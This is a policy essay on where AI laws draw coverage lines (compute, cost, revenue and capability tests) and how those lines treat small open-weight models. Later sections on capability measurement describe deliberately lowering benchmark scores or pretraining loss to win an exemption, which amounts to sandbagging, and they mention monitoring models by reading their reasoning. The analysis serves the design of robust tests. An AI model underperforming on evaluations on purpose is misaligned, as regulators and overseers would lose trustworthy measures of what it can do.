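Some bills have measured training in dollars, which is closely related to measuring it in operations because more operations cost more money. At 40% of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour. If renting one costs $2 an hour, training costs about $140,000 for 10^23 operations, $14 million for 10^25 and $140 million for 10^26. California's vetoed SB 1047 paired 10^26 operations with a cost of $100 million, which is in the same range.

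A cost threshold loosens as chips become cheaper, because a fixed sum buys more computation every year, while a compute threshold stays the same. The cost of a training run also depends partly on accounting, since a developer can negotiate a discount or own its chips, but the number of operations is the same either way.

A low cost threshold is also the most likely of these tests to cover a local model. Michigan's H.B. 4668, as CSIS describes it, would cover a developer that spent more than $5 million on computing for a model and more than $100 million on all its models in the previous 12 months. CSIS thinks the aim was to cover DeepSeek-R1, which reportedly cost about $6 million. At $2 per GPU-hour, $5 million buys 3.6 × 10^24 operations, and training Qwen3-32B took nearly twice that many. Its developer, Alibaba, almost certainly spends enough to meet the second condition. The bill, which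 is still at an early stage, could therefore cover a model that runs on a gaming card, which none of the enacted state laws do.

Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, make the more basic objection that it can be unclear whose spending counts towards a model's cost. One company may do the initial training and another the fine-tuning, and a third may combine the result with a different model. Their example is a 70B model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama on about a million worked answers from a stronger model. They estimate that the final training cost under $1,000 and that all the research behind the model, by both companies, cost close to $1 billion. The first figure may be a little low, since a million answers of 5,000 tokens each would take about 2 × 10^21 operations, or $3,000 at the price above. Even so, a $5 million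 threshold would cover the model if all the research counted, but the model would fall below it by a factor of more than a thousand if only the final training counted. Compute thresholds have the same problem in a milder form, since a law still has to say whose operations count.

### The case for revenue

Appenzeller and Perault work for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and profits if they avoid regulation. Their post is openly about how to "carve out Little Tech", but their argument deserves an answer despite the firm's financial interest.

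Supporters of a revenue threshold say that compute and cost measure how ambitious a developer is, and that start-ups have to be ambitious to compete. A young company may raise $100 million, spend most of it on one training run and have no compliance staff. Revenue comes later, and a company with plenty of it can afford lawyers and auditors. Supporters also argue that technical limits become outdated. In 2023 the campaign group PauseAI proposed requiring government approval for models above 1 billion parameters. Two years later almost every commercial model was above that limit, and many phones could run a model that exceeded it.

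How well a revenue threshold works depends on the figure. Appenzeller and Perault criticise a Colorado proposal that exempted only developers with revenue below $5 million, because many start-ups earn more. They are less critical of a Texas proposal with a threshold of $100 billion, which they think would still separate small companies from large ones. But in 2025 that threshold would have exempted OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers that most frontier laws are meant to cover.

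A test based only on revenue would also be bad for people who run models at home, because many of the small models they use come from large companies, including Alibaba, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Without a compute line, a $500 million revenue test would put duties on Alibaba for publishing the 0.6B Qwen3 model, which fits on an old phone, while a start-up could release a model a thousand times larger with no duties. Current American laws avoid this only because a developer must cross 10^26 training operations before its revenue matters.

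A pure revenue test would also fail in the opposite way, by placing no duties on a rich laboratory with nothing to sell. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls this the "Ilya loophole", presumably after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence had no product when it raised $1 billion in 2024 from investors including a16z.

The July FRONTIER Act closes the loophole only in its lowest tier, where, as the post notes, duties apply from the day a developer crosses the compute line. Under the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, a developer must meet both the revenue and the spending thresholds to enter the second tier. A laboratory that spent $10 billion over three years and sold nothing would therefore stay in the lowest tier. It would have to report incidents and publish information about models it released, but it wouldn't need a safety framework or an annual audit. Requiring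 developers to meet either threshold, rather than both, would close the gap but would also cover some start-ups that a16z wants to protect.

### Is the EU's 10^25 out of date?

The EU chose its second line in 2023, when very few models exceeded it. In April 2026, the regulatory news service MLex reported that tens of models were likely to pass it in the coming months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it hadn't committed to doing so. The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, without reopening the AI Act. Its July 2025 guidelines promise a review when practical experience or the market makes one necessary, but give no date.

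The line could be out of date in two opposite ways. If it is meant to identify the most advanced models, it is too low, because a model at 10^25 is no longer among them. The Act supports this reading, since it defines systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models. If the line is meant to identify models that can do a certain amount of damage, it may now be too high because training methods have improved, a concern the Carnegie Endowment also notes.

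The gap between the two readings is large. The estimate behind MIRI's treaty is that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, an ability that took 10^25 operations in late 2023 would take about 4 × 10^23 in late 2026, which is less than Meta used for Llama 3 8B. The estimate is for the field as a whole and may not hold for very small models, so the exact figure means little. But a line that followed a fixed level of ability would clearly move down into the range of home computers while the frontier moved up.

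Because the Commission can designate models below the line, it could raise the general line to reduce paperwork and still cover a smaller model that turned out to be dangerous. The American laws give regulators no such power. According to CSIS, an early version of SB 53 would have required California's attorney general to report to the legislature on dangerous models from smaller developers, but covering them would have taken a new law. The final text omits even this reporting requirement.

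California kept a regular review, in which the Department of Technology recommends changes and the legislature decides. The Great American AI Act would have required a federal official to make yearly recommendations from 2028. The July FRONTIER Act, whose thresholds can only rise, requires a review at least every two years, and any increase would take effect at least 180 days after publication.

### Does a higher threshold protect small models?

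People who want to protect small models often ask for higher thresholds, and sometimes they are right. In the consultation on its guidelines, the European Commission initially proposed a threshold below 10^23. Several of its example models between that threshold and 10^23 came from universities and non-profit groups that had trained them only for research. The Commission decided that such models didn't represent what the Act should cover, and raised the threshold to 10^23.

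But raising a threshold only helps models that lie between the old value and the new one. If the EU raised its second threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, the hypothetical 70B model and Llama 3.1 405B would escape the heavier duties. The other five models in the first table were never subject to them. In the United States, raising the threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 would exempt no local model, because none is above 10^26 now. It would benefit the few companies that train the largest models.

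The compute used to train small models also rises towards a fixed line, even when the models don't get any bigger. Meta's Llama 2 7B took about 8 × 10^22 operations to train in 2023, which is below the EU's first line. Llama 3 8B, released nine months later, took nearly nine times as many because Meta used far more data. Developers train small models on more data because this can improve them without making them more expensive to run. Raising the EU's first line might therefore only restore the coverage the Commission originally intended.

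Raising a threshold can backfire. If a law covers only the largest training runs, critics may object that it misses cheap, capable models, and legislators may respond by adding a second test. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act had such a test. CSIS reports that the bill would have covered models trained on a larger model's outputs if they cost at least $5 million, in addition to models above its main threshold of 10^26 operations and $100 million. The legislature later dropped the second test. Michigan's bill has no compute threshold, and its $5 million test would probably cover Qwen3-32B. California's law would exempt that model even if Alibaba trained it on ten times as much data.

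## Drawing the line by capability: the legal clauses tried so far

A law could cover cheap but capable models if it set the line by what a model can do instead of what it took to build. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI proposed a line of this kind in *Governance of superintelligence* in May 2023. They wanted an international authority to inspect and audit the most powerful systems, with companies and open-source projects free of licences and audits below "a significant capability threshold". They didn't specify the threshold, but they thought the risks of existing systems were similar to those of other internet technologies. GPT-4 was two months old, so the threshold was presumably above its capabilities.

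A statute that draws the line by capability has to specify who judges the model, when, and on what evidence, and what happens if the judgement is wrong. California's SB 1047 contained two capability clauses when the state Senate passed it in May 2024, but lost both within about a month.

### SB 1047's equivalent-capability clause

The Senate's text covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model that its developer could reasonably expect to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with that much compute in 2024.

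The second test would have been awkward to apply. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for the bill's June hearing, estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth of that compute. A developer would have had to predict its own model's scores and compare them with those of a model that nobody was known to have built.

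The fixed date made the clause stricter every year. The estimate behind MIRI's treaty is that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold annually. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations in 2024 would take about 10^25 in 2026 and 4 × 10^24 in 2027. Alibaba used more than that last amount to train Qwen3-32B, which runs on a gaming card. So the clause would have reached home computers within about three years without amendment. That suits a law aimed at a fixed level of danger, but it is also the drift that Vitalik Buterin complained about.

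### How a developer would have claimed the limited duty exemption

The bill addressed that complaint with the limited duty exemption. A covered model qualified if its developer could show that it had no "hazardous capability" and would not come close to having one, allowing for a safety margin and for changes people might make after training. The hazards were mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model committing crimes on its own, and other harms of comparable gravity.

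The developer made this judgement itself, before training began. It then sent a certificate explaining its reasons to the Frontier Model Division, a new state office, which didn't have to approve it. A developer that couldn't certify the model in advance had to follow the bill's safety rules during training, but could test the finished model and claim the exemption then.

Most developers of small models would probably not have needed elaborate tests. Under the bill, a model qualified for the exemption if it was no more capable in general than a model that already had the exemption, or than an uncovered model that plainly had no hazardous capability. Once one company had shown that its model qualified, developers of models that were no more capable could cite that result. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger thezvi, who supported the bill, considered this an excellent way to avoid burdening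 harmless models.

The comparison suits general-purpose models but works badly for specialised ones. A small model trained heavily on virology could score below an exempt chatbot on general benchmarks and still be much more useful to someone making a pathogen. The developer would still have been accountable for the claim that its model wasn't hazardous, but the shortcut gave it little reason to check whether that was true.

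Under the definition, a capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring it out. That standard is demanding but realistic for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain.

The other detail was a test of marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. A capability was hazardous only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult" to cause without a covered model. An amendment in early June narrowed this to covered models without the exemption, so a developer could count every exempt model among the existing tools. thezvi welcomed the change because it compared a new model with everything short of the state of the art.

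The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection disliked the marginal test. Under that test, it said, the bill might not cover a robot that goes on a stabbing spree, because the robot's creator could just as easily have used a knife. The committee replaced the test with a narrower exclusion for harm from information that is already public. It admitted that this exclusion was also imperfect, because the public information might have come from another advanced AI.

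### Why critics feared the certificate

The developer signed the certificate under penalty of perjury, which is a felony in California. Many in the industry took this to mean that an engineer could go to prison for a wrong prediction about a model that didn't exist yet.

That reading was too harsh, because perjury requires a person to state something they know to be false. The bill also treated a good-faith error as compliance if the developer reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other duties. Still, the fear had some basis. There was no settled method for showing that a model lacked a hazardous capability, and a prosecutor could argue that a developer had known its evidence was thin. That risk might well have led a volunteer to give up on the exemption or the model.

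In the committee's version, the attorney general could seek a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $100 million, the maximums would be $10 million and $30 million. A court could also order the developer to delete the weights, but only after harm or when there was an imminent threat to public safety. The committee's summary lists no such condition for the civil penalties, so a developer might have had to pay one for a breach that hurt nobody.

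### What replaced the two clauses

Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, removed the two clauses about two weeks apart and for different reasons. He removed the equivalent-capability clause first, in early June. From then on, the bill covered a new model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. This made it easy for academics and small companies to tell whether the bill applied to them.

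It also reversed how the law's strength would change as computing got cheaper. As thezvi puts it, "Where the law previously strengthened over time, now it weakens further." The post cites rough estimates from early 2024 that 10^26 operations already cost between $70 million and $110 million, so the dollar figure was about to become the deciding limit.

The limited duty exemption survived that round with softer wording. To qualify, developers had to give "reasonable assurance" that a model had no hazardous capability, rather than "reasonably exclude the possibility" of one, and the text said this did not mean certainty. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then removed the exemption. The committee thought the bill assumed that models above a certain amount of compute were inherently risky, so it made little sense to exempt some of them entirely.

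The committee also found the timing confusing, and quoted the California Chamber of Commerce, which called it a "perpetual catch-22". The Chamber argued that a developer had to test a model to learn whether it qualified, but couldn't train it until it had decided whether it qualified. The Chamber concluded that the bill prevented companies from training frontier models at all, but a developer that couldn't certify its model could still train it under the safety rules. The Chamber was right that deciding before training was a problem, because the developer had to predict what its model would be able to do, and one using an unusual new method would have had the weakest basis for that prediction.

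The bill still included a capability test, but cost and compute now determined which developers were covered. Before release, a covered developer had to assess whether its model could cause a critical harm, and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of doing so. This solved the timing problem, since the developer would have a finished model to test. It also meant that nobody had to assess a cheap model.

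Critics still found the question too vague. Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, written after the August changes, notes that the listed harms included "providing precise instructions" for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Users could get nearly any model of the time to do that, depending on how a court understood "precise". The post predicts that courts and juries would settle such points only after something had gone wrong, leaving developers of open models uncertain until then. It adds that safeguards against harmful fine-tuning might make a model perform worse, and that the bill didn't say how much performance a developer had to give up.

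### The fine-tuning line and the veto

Fine-tuning was hard to fit into any version of the bill. Retraining can change what a model does, so the bill had to define when the original developer stopped being responsible for the result. The early June text put the line at 25% of the original training compute. The committee changed this to 3 × 10^25 operations, and in August the legislature added that the fine-tuning also had to cost more than $10 million. A model fine-tuned below that line counted as a derivative of the original, and the person who made it was not a "developer".

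The committee had doubts about its own number. It cited OpenAI's advice that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, and a leaked estimate that GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. Compute is therefore a poor guide to who made a model dangerous, even though it can show who did most of the work on it.

At the chip prices used earlier, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $43 million, so the $10 million condition would have made no difference until prices fell by more than three quarters. In 2024 it mainly served to reassure people, since no hobbyist or small start-up was going to spend $10 million on fine-tuning.

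Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. The clause that Wiener dropped in June would have partly met Newsom's objection about smaller models, because it covered cheap models that performed like expensive ones. It would not have covered specialised models with ordinary scores on general benchmarks, which were Newsom's main example.

### A short form for harmless systems

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, proposed a capability exemption that an official would oversee. Its model bill of April 2024, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, would have set up a federal agency to license advanced AI. Developers of systems that clearly posed no major security risk could have used a fast-track form instead of a full application. The group's examples of such systems included self-driving cars, fraud detection and recommendation engines.

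These cases are easy because a system's purpose reveals most of what it can do. An official can rule out knowledge of nerve agents in a fraud detector without testing it. A general-purpose language model has no specific purpose to state on the form, so a local chatbot would struggle to qualify however weak it was. The agency could have solved this by publishing a list of models it considered harmless and exempting any model no more capable than one on the list. This would use the same comparison as SB 1047, but the agency would be responsible for errors in the list, and volunteers wouldn't have to swear to anything.

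### Designation and rebuttal in the EU

The EU AI Act is the only law in force among these examples. It treats a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if the model has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have them, but a model above that threshold can be excluded, and one below it included, on the basis of its capabilities.

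A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. With the notification, it can argue that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception. The provider has to make the case, and the presumption stands if the Commission finds its arguments insufficient. A developer usually knows its compute budget well before training ends, so it may have to argue from forecasts, as under SB 1047. The consequences of losing are milder than under that bill, because the provider does not argue under oath, and if it argued honestly and lost, it has the ordinary duties for a model with systemic risk.

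In the other direction, the Commission can designate a model below the line, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. An annex to the Act lists what it should consider:

- the number of parameters, the training data and the compute
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- benchmark results, including how autonomous and adaptable the model is
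- how many businesses and individuals in the EU use it

The Act presumes a high impact on the market if a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This test suits cloud services better than local models, because people who download weights don't usually register with anyone. A popular local model could be on a million computers without meeting the condition.

A designated provider can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months, but only with new and detailed reasons. For an open-weight model, designating too late is a more serious mistake than designating unnecessarily, because the provider would have to assess and reduce the risks of a model that strangers had already copied.

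The definition also limits what designation can do, because it compares a model with the most advanced ones and so the threshold rises as the frontier advances. A local model that matches the frontier of 18 months ago doesn't have high-impact capabilities under this definition, even if it can do everything that worried regulators then. The Commission could rely on the model's reach instead, or interpret "equivalent" broadly, but the Act doesn't set a fixed level of danger.

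### The White House framework nobody can read

The newest capability test is in a voluntary American framework for testing AI models before release. President Trump signed an order on advanced AI in June 2026, and his administration finished the framework around 1 August. According to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources, the government asks for a model only if an American company made it, the company keeps the weights private, and the model shows state-of-the-art ability in cybersecurity and hacking on benchmarks.

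The sources expected companies and officials to disagree about what "state-of-the-art" means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to take part, while SpaceX and Meta might not. As in the EU, the threshold changes as the best models improve. A company that misjudges whether its models qualify breaks no law, but executives told the Journal that skipping the review would be risky if safety concerns came up later. OpenAI had delayed its latest models while the administration completed the framework, so companies do seem to feel pressure to take part.

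The exemption for open-weight models depends on how the developer releases a model and sets no limit on what the model can do. Dahlkamp and colleagues described the exempt models as lower-cost and not yet a match for the best American products. While that remains true, the exemption makes little difference, because most of those models wouldn't meet the "state-of-the-art" condition anyway. Once an open-weight model reaches the top of the cyber benchmarks, the exemption will cover a model whose release the government can't reverse.

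All of this rests on what people told reporters, since the administration has kept the text secret. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration previewed the framework with selected companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. Developers who were left out can't read an exemption they may depend on. In September, more than 25 organisations asked the administration to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy entrenches the largest laboratories, as *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports.

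The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the text under the Freedom of Information Act. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the first batch of 132 pages was almost entirely redacted. On 30 October the government refused to release any of 30 further records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that one is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government cited exemptions for classified information, material that other laws keep secret, and internal deliberations.

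Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the administration has changed the framework since July. Two later announcements concern the same companies. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary safety commitments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its subjects as internal controls, audits and board oversight, which govern how a company runs itself more than which models the government tests.

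Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. Its leaders include the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). The force might take over or rewrite the framework, but Trump gave no details of its powers or planned actions (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

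### One 30B model under each clause

Suppose an American start-up trains a 30-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens late in 2026 and publishes the weights. Training takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations and costs about $2.5 million. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights take up 15 GB, so the model runs on a gaming graphics card. On general benchmarks it matches Grok 3, a frontier model of February 2025 that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The table treats both versions of SB 1047 as if they had become law.

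| Clause | Is the model covered? | Who judges, and when | What follows from a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, Senate text | Yes, unless it gets the exemption | The developer, before or after training | No penalty for an honest error reported in time; perjury for a knowing falsehood |
| SB 1047, final text | No, because it cost far less than $100 million | The developer, from its computing costs | A dangerous cheap model stays outside until the legislature acts |
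| EU AI Act, systemic risk | No, unless the Commission designates it | The Commission, at any time | The Commission can designate late; the provider can seek review after six months |
| White House framework | No, because its weights are open | The developer and the White House, before release | No legal penalty |

Only the Senate's text requires anyone to consider whether this model is dangerous. The start-up might meet that requirement in an afternoon if a model at least as capable already had the exemption. But if the developers of Grok 3 and its rivals had all failed to get an exemption, the start-up would need its own evidence that experts couldn't fine-tune the model into something hazardous. Gathering it could easily cost more than the training did.

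If the same model also equalled the best closed models at breaking into computer systems, the Senate's text would still cover it, and it probably could not qualify for the exemption. The final text would still exclude it on cost. The Commission would have a much stronger case for designating it, but would probably have to make that case after the weights were public. The White House framework would still exempt the model, but if the start-up kept the weights on its own servers, the government would ask to test it first.

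## How a model's capability could be measured for a legal test

According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. The compute threshold in the American state laws therefore excludes some of the world's strongest models as well as small ones, which is a good reason to measure capability directly. SB 1047's first version and the EU AI Act both refer to capability, but neither sets a test and a pass mark.

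Any such test would have to guard against developers deliberately lowering their models' scores. A developer who wants an exemption needs a low score, and it is easy to make a model do badly. People who look for cheating look for inflated scores, because developers normally want high ones.

### A single benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks. The tester runs the model on all of them and reports the share it gets right. The test is cheap and easy to repeat, but a benchmark stays informative for only a few years.

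MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic subjects, is a typical example of a benchmark that has become less useful for telling strong models apart. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting the results. A pass mark of 85% would have picked out GPT-4 as exceptional in 2023, but GPT-4.1, a much better model, scored less than four points higher two years later.

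A developer that knows the test questions could fine-tune its model to answer only those questions wrongly and so qualify for an exemption, and ordinary users would hardly notice. Keeping the questions secret would prevent this, but then the developer couldn't check in advance whether its model was exempt.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

An index can outlast any one benchmark by combining many of different difficulty. Epoch AI calculates its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from scores on 41 benchmarks. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, each model has a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, with

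expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 145 and an a of 0.1, a model at 135 should score 27% and a model at 155 should score 73%.

C and D are unknown at the start, so software adjusts the values for every model and benchmark together until the expected scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that a model is rated as capable if it does well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark is rated as hard if capable models do badly on it. This is less circular than it sounds because the tests overlap. A 2023 model and a 2026 model may have no benchmark in common, but models released in between were tested on some of each one's benchmarks.

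The formula fixes only the models' relative positions, so the scale needs two anchors, just as Celsius needs a freezing point and a boiling point. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* gives the anchors as Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch AI also publishes a 90% interval for most scores. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a 5-point interval means a model's position is uncertain by about four months of progress. The last column of the table shows the same conversion for each model.

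| Model | ECI | 90% interval | Width, in months of frontier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 156.4 to 161.5 | 4 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 145.0 | 142.1 to 148.1 | 5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 142.4 | 139.1 to 144.2 | 4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 136.8 | 127.5 to 139.4 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 87.3 | 63.1 to 99.4 | 31 |

An uncertainty of four months is tolerable for tracking an industry but awkward for deciding who needs a licence. The uncertainty is often greater for small models, the ones an exemption would cover. Epoch's staff say they prioritise testing frontier models, so their coverage of smaller ones is "spottier".

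A law would have to specify which end of the interval counts. Suppose the threshold is 135, which falls within gpt-oss-20b's interval. The model is exempt if the law covers only models whose whole interval lies above the threshold, but covered if the law exempts only models whose whole interval lies below it. The first rule also rewards developers for avoiding tests, since fewer results usually mean a wider interval.

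A legal test based on a capability index would also have to name which version of the index it uses. Anthropic runs its own version with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's, according to a profile titled *Epoch AI*. OpenAI's o3 is 22 points ahead of GPT-4o on Anthropic's version and 18 points ahead on Epoch's. Neither figure is wrong, but the regulator's choice of version could determine whether a start-up with a model near the line is exempt.

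More fundamentally, an index reduces a model's capabilities to one number, so it would miss a specialised virology model, as SB 1047's comparison would have. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* experiments with measuring four separate skills instead of one, which would better describe a model with uneven abilities. The statute would then need four pass marks or a formula for combining the four scores.

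### Tests for a specific danger

Tests for specific dangerous abilities would catch the virology model. Some developers already name such abilities in their safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of helping people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

To measure hacking ability, testers can give the model a deliberately vulnerable computer and see whether it breaks in. Biology is harder to test because nobody can responsibly check whether a model's instructions produce a working pathogen, so testers mostly use written questions about laboratory work. A model can answer these well and still be little help to a beginner in a lab. The tests produce a separate score for each hazard and miss any hazard that nobody thought to test for.

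Refusals can make a model's test score too low to be meaningful. A model that refuses every question about nerve agents scores zero even if it could answer them, and a user with the weights can train the refusals away in an afternoon. Testers therefore need to remove the refusals first. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post about that model's release, complains that the British government's testers apparently had only shallow access to the model and might have missed abilities that users would later bring out. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off.

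Open-weight models are easier to test in that testers can do anything to them that a user could, without the developer's permission. But testers still can't try techniques that nobody has invented yet.

### Trials of how much a model helps people

An uplift trial directly measures how much a model helps people. Researchers ask novices to carry out a harmless simulation of the key steps in, for example, making a biological weapon. Only some of the novices have access to the model, and the result is the difference in success rate between the two groups. Of these methods, this is the closest to a measure of marginal risk.

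Measuring uplift in a trial is also slow and expensive. Suppose 20% of novices succeed without the model and 30% succeed with it. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. With 50 in each group, the margin of error is about 17 percentage points, so a result of "no significant uplift" would be weak evidence that the model doesn't help. A developer hoping for an exemption would prefer a small trial and participants who are bad at using AI, because both make uplift harder to detect.

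A trial's result also depends on which tools the control group can use. If its members can use every model already on the market, a new model that is slightly better than the last one adds only a little help and passes. Ten such improvements could take models from harmless to dangerous without any model failing the test. If the control group has only a search engine, the trial measures the accumulated change, but it also attributes to the newest model help that people could already get from earlier ones. The search engine seems the better comparison for a law meant to identify when a class of models has become dangerous.

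### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, so a tester can take text that the model has never seen and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. For T tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_T,

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) / T

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its loss is 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, meaning that on average it is as unsure as if it were choosing between four equally likely options. Lower values of both mean better predictions. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) shows that the loss is also the average amount of information needed to store each token using the model's predictions, which is why researchers describe training a language model as training a compressor.

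There is some evidence that language models which predict text well are also good at other tasks. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Pass, 2026) cites earlier work that found a close correlation between how well models compress text and how they score on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks.

The test needs no answer key and hardly any computation. Running a 32B model over a million tokens takes about 6 × 10^16 operations, or five minutes at the peak speed of a good gaming card. This would be the most practical of the measures for a volunteer.

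### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's reply

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity to set limits on frontier models. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), published on 22 November, gave the company's figures and argued that progress in prediction is the main source of surprising new abilities. He expected more "transformative capabilities" at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's measure, though he said he didn't know what they would be.

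Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes a proposal for developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not cross one until they can understand and monitor AI well enough to reach a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone was a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for limits on 30 November, with safeguards required before each step up.

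The proposal was about the largest laboratories, but a legislature could use the same number to exempt every model whose loss stays above some value. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December, and his main objection applies even more strongly to an exemption.

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to reward it for solving problems and behaving as a useful assistant. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss Pachocki published describes the model after pretraining, so it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning. Faisal reports that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a loss of about 0.90 but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the ECI. GPT-4.5 has a better loss, 0.876, but scores only 137, so a limit of 0.89 would have blocked it and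 allowed o3, which scores higher.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds a longer gap in OpenAI's graph, where GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Epoch puts them 27 points apart. (OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens in between, and Mowshowitz isn't sure the graph corrects for that.)

Kaplan concludes that a model's loss tends to indicate the minimum it can do, but not the maximum. An exemption needs a measure of the maximum, because it is meant to identify models that can't do much. A low loss is therefore a reason to examine a model more closely, but a high loss is only weak evidence that the model is harmless.

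In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how quickly a perplexity threshold would go out of date. He fitted a formula to predict the ECI scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, from 8B to 1 trillion parameters, from their pretraining loss and release date. At the same loss, models gained 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight models. A small model released two years after the law passed could therefore have the same loss as an exempt model released when it passed, but score about 14 points higher, roughly what the best open-weight models gain in a year. Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to closed models, but the exemption concerns small open-weight ones.

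Kaplan and others also worry about how developers would respond to a cap. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, summarises two of the risks: laboratories would rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and they could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

Comparing models from different developers is easier. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes each token easier to predict. Suppose two models each need 1,000 bits to store the same passage. If one splits it into 500 tokens and the other into 800, their perplexities are 4 and 2.4, although they predict the passage equally well. Dividing the bits by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the difference, and Ivanov made a correction of this kind. A regulator would also have to test every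 model on the same unseen text, since Anthropic and OpenAI each measured loss on their own data.

Developers could also deliberately worsen a model's loss so that it tests as less capable, and this is harder to fix. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on any text containing a Z, because it gives that letter zero probability, but it could still be arbitrarily capable. Inspectors would notice this, but a developer could worsen the loss more subtly with almost no effect on what users care about. Many developers of local models also publish only the finished model, so outsiders couldn't measure the loss it had at the end of pretraining.

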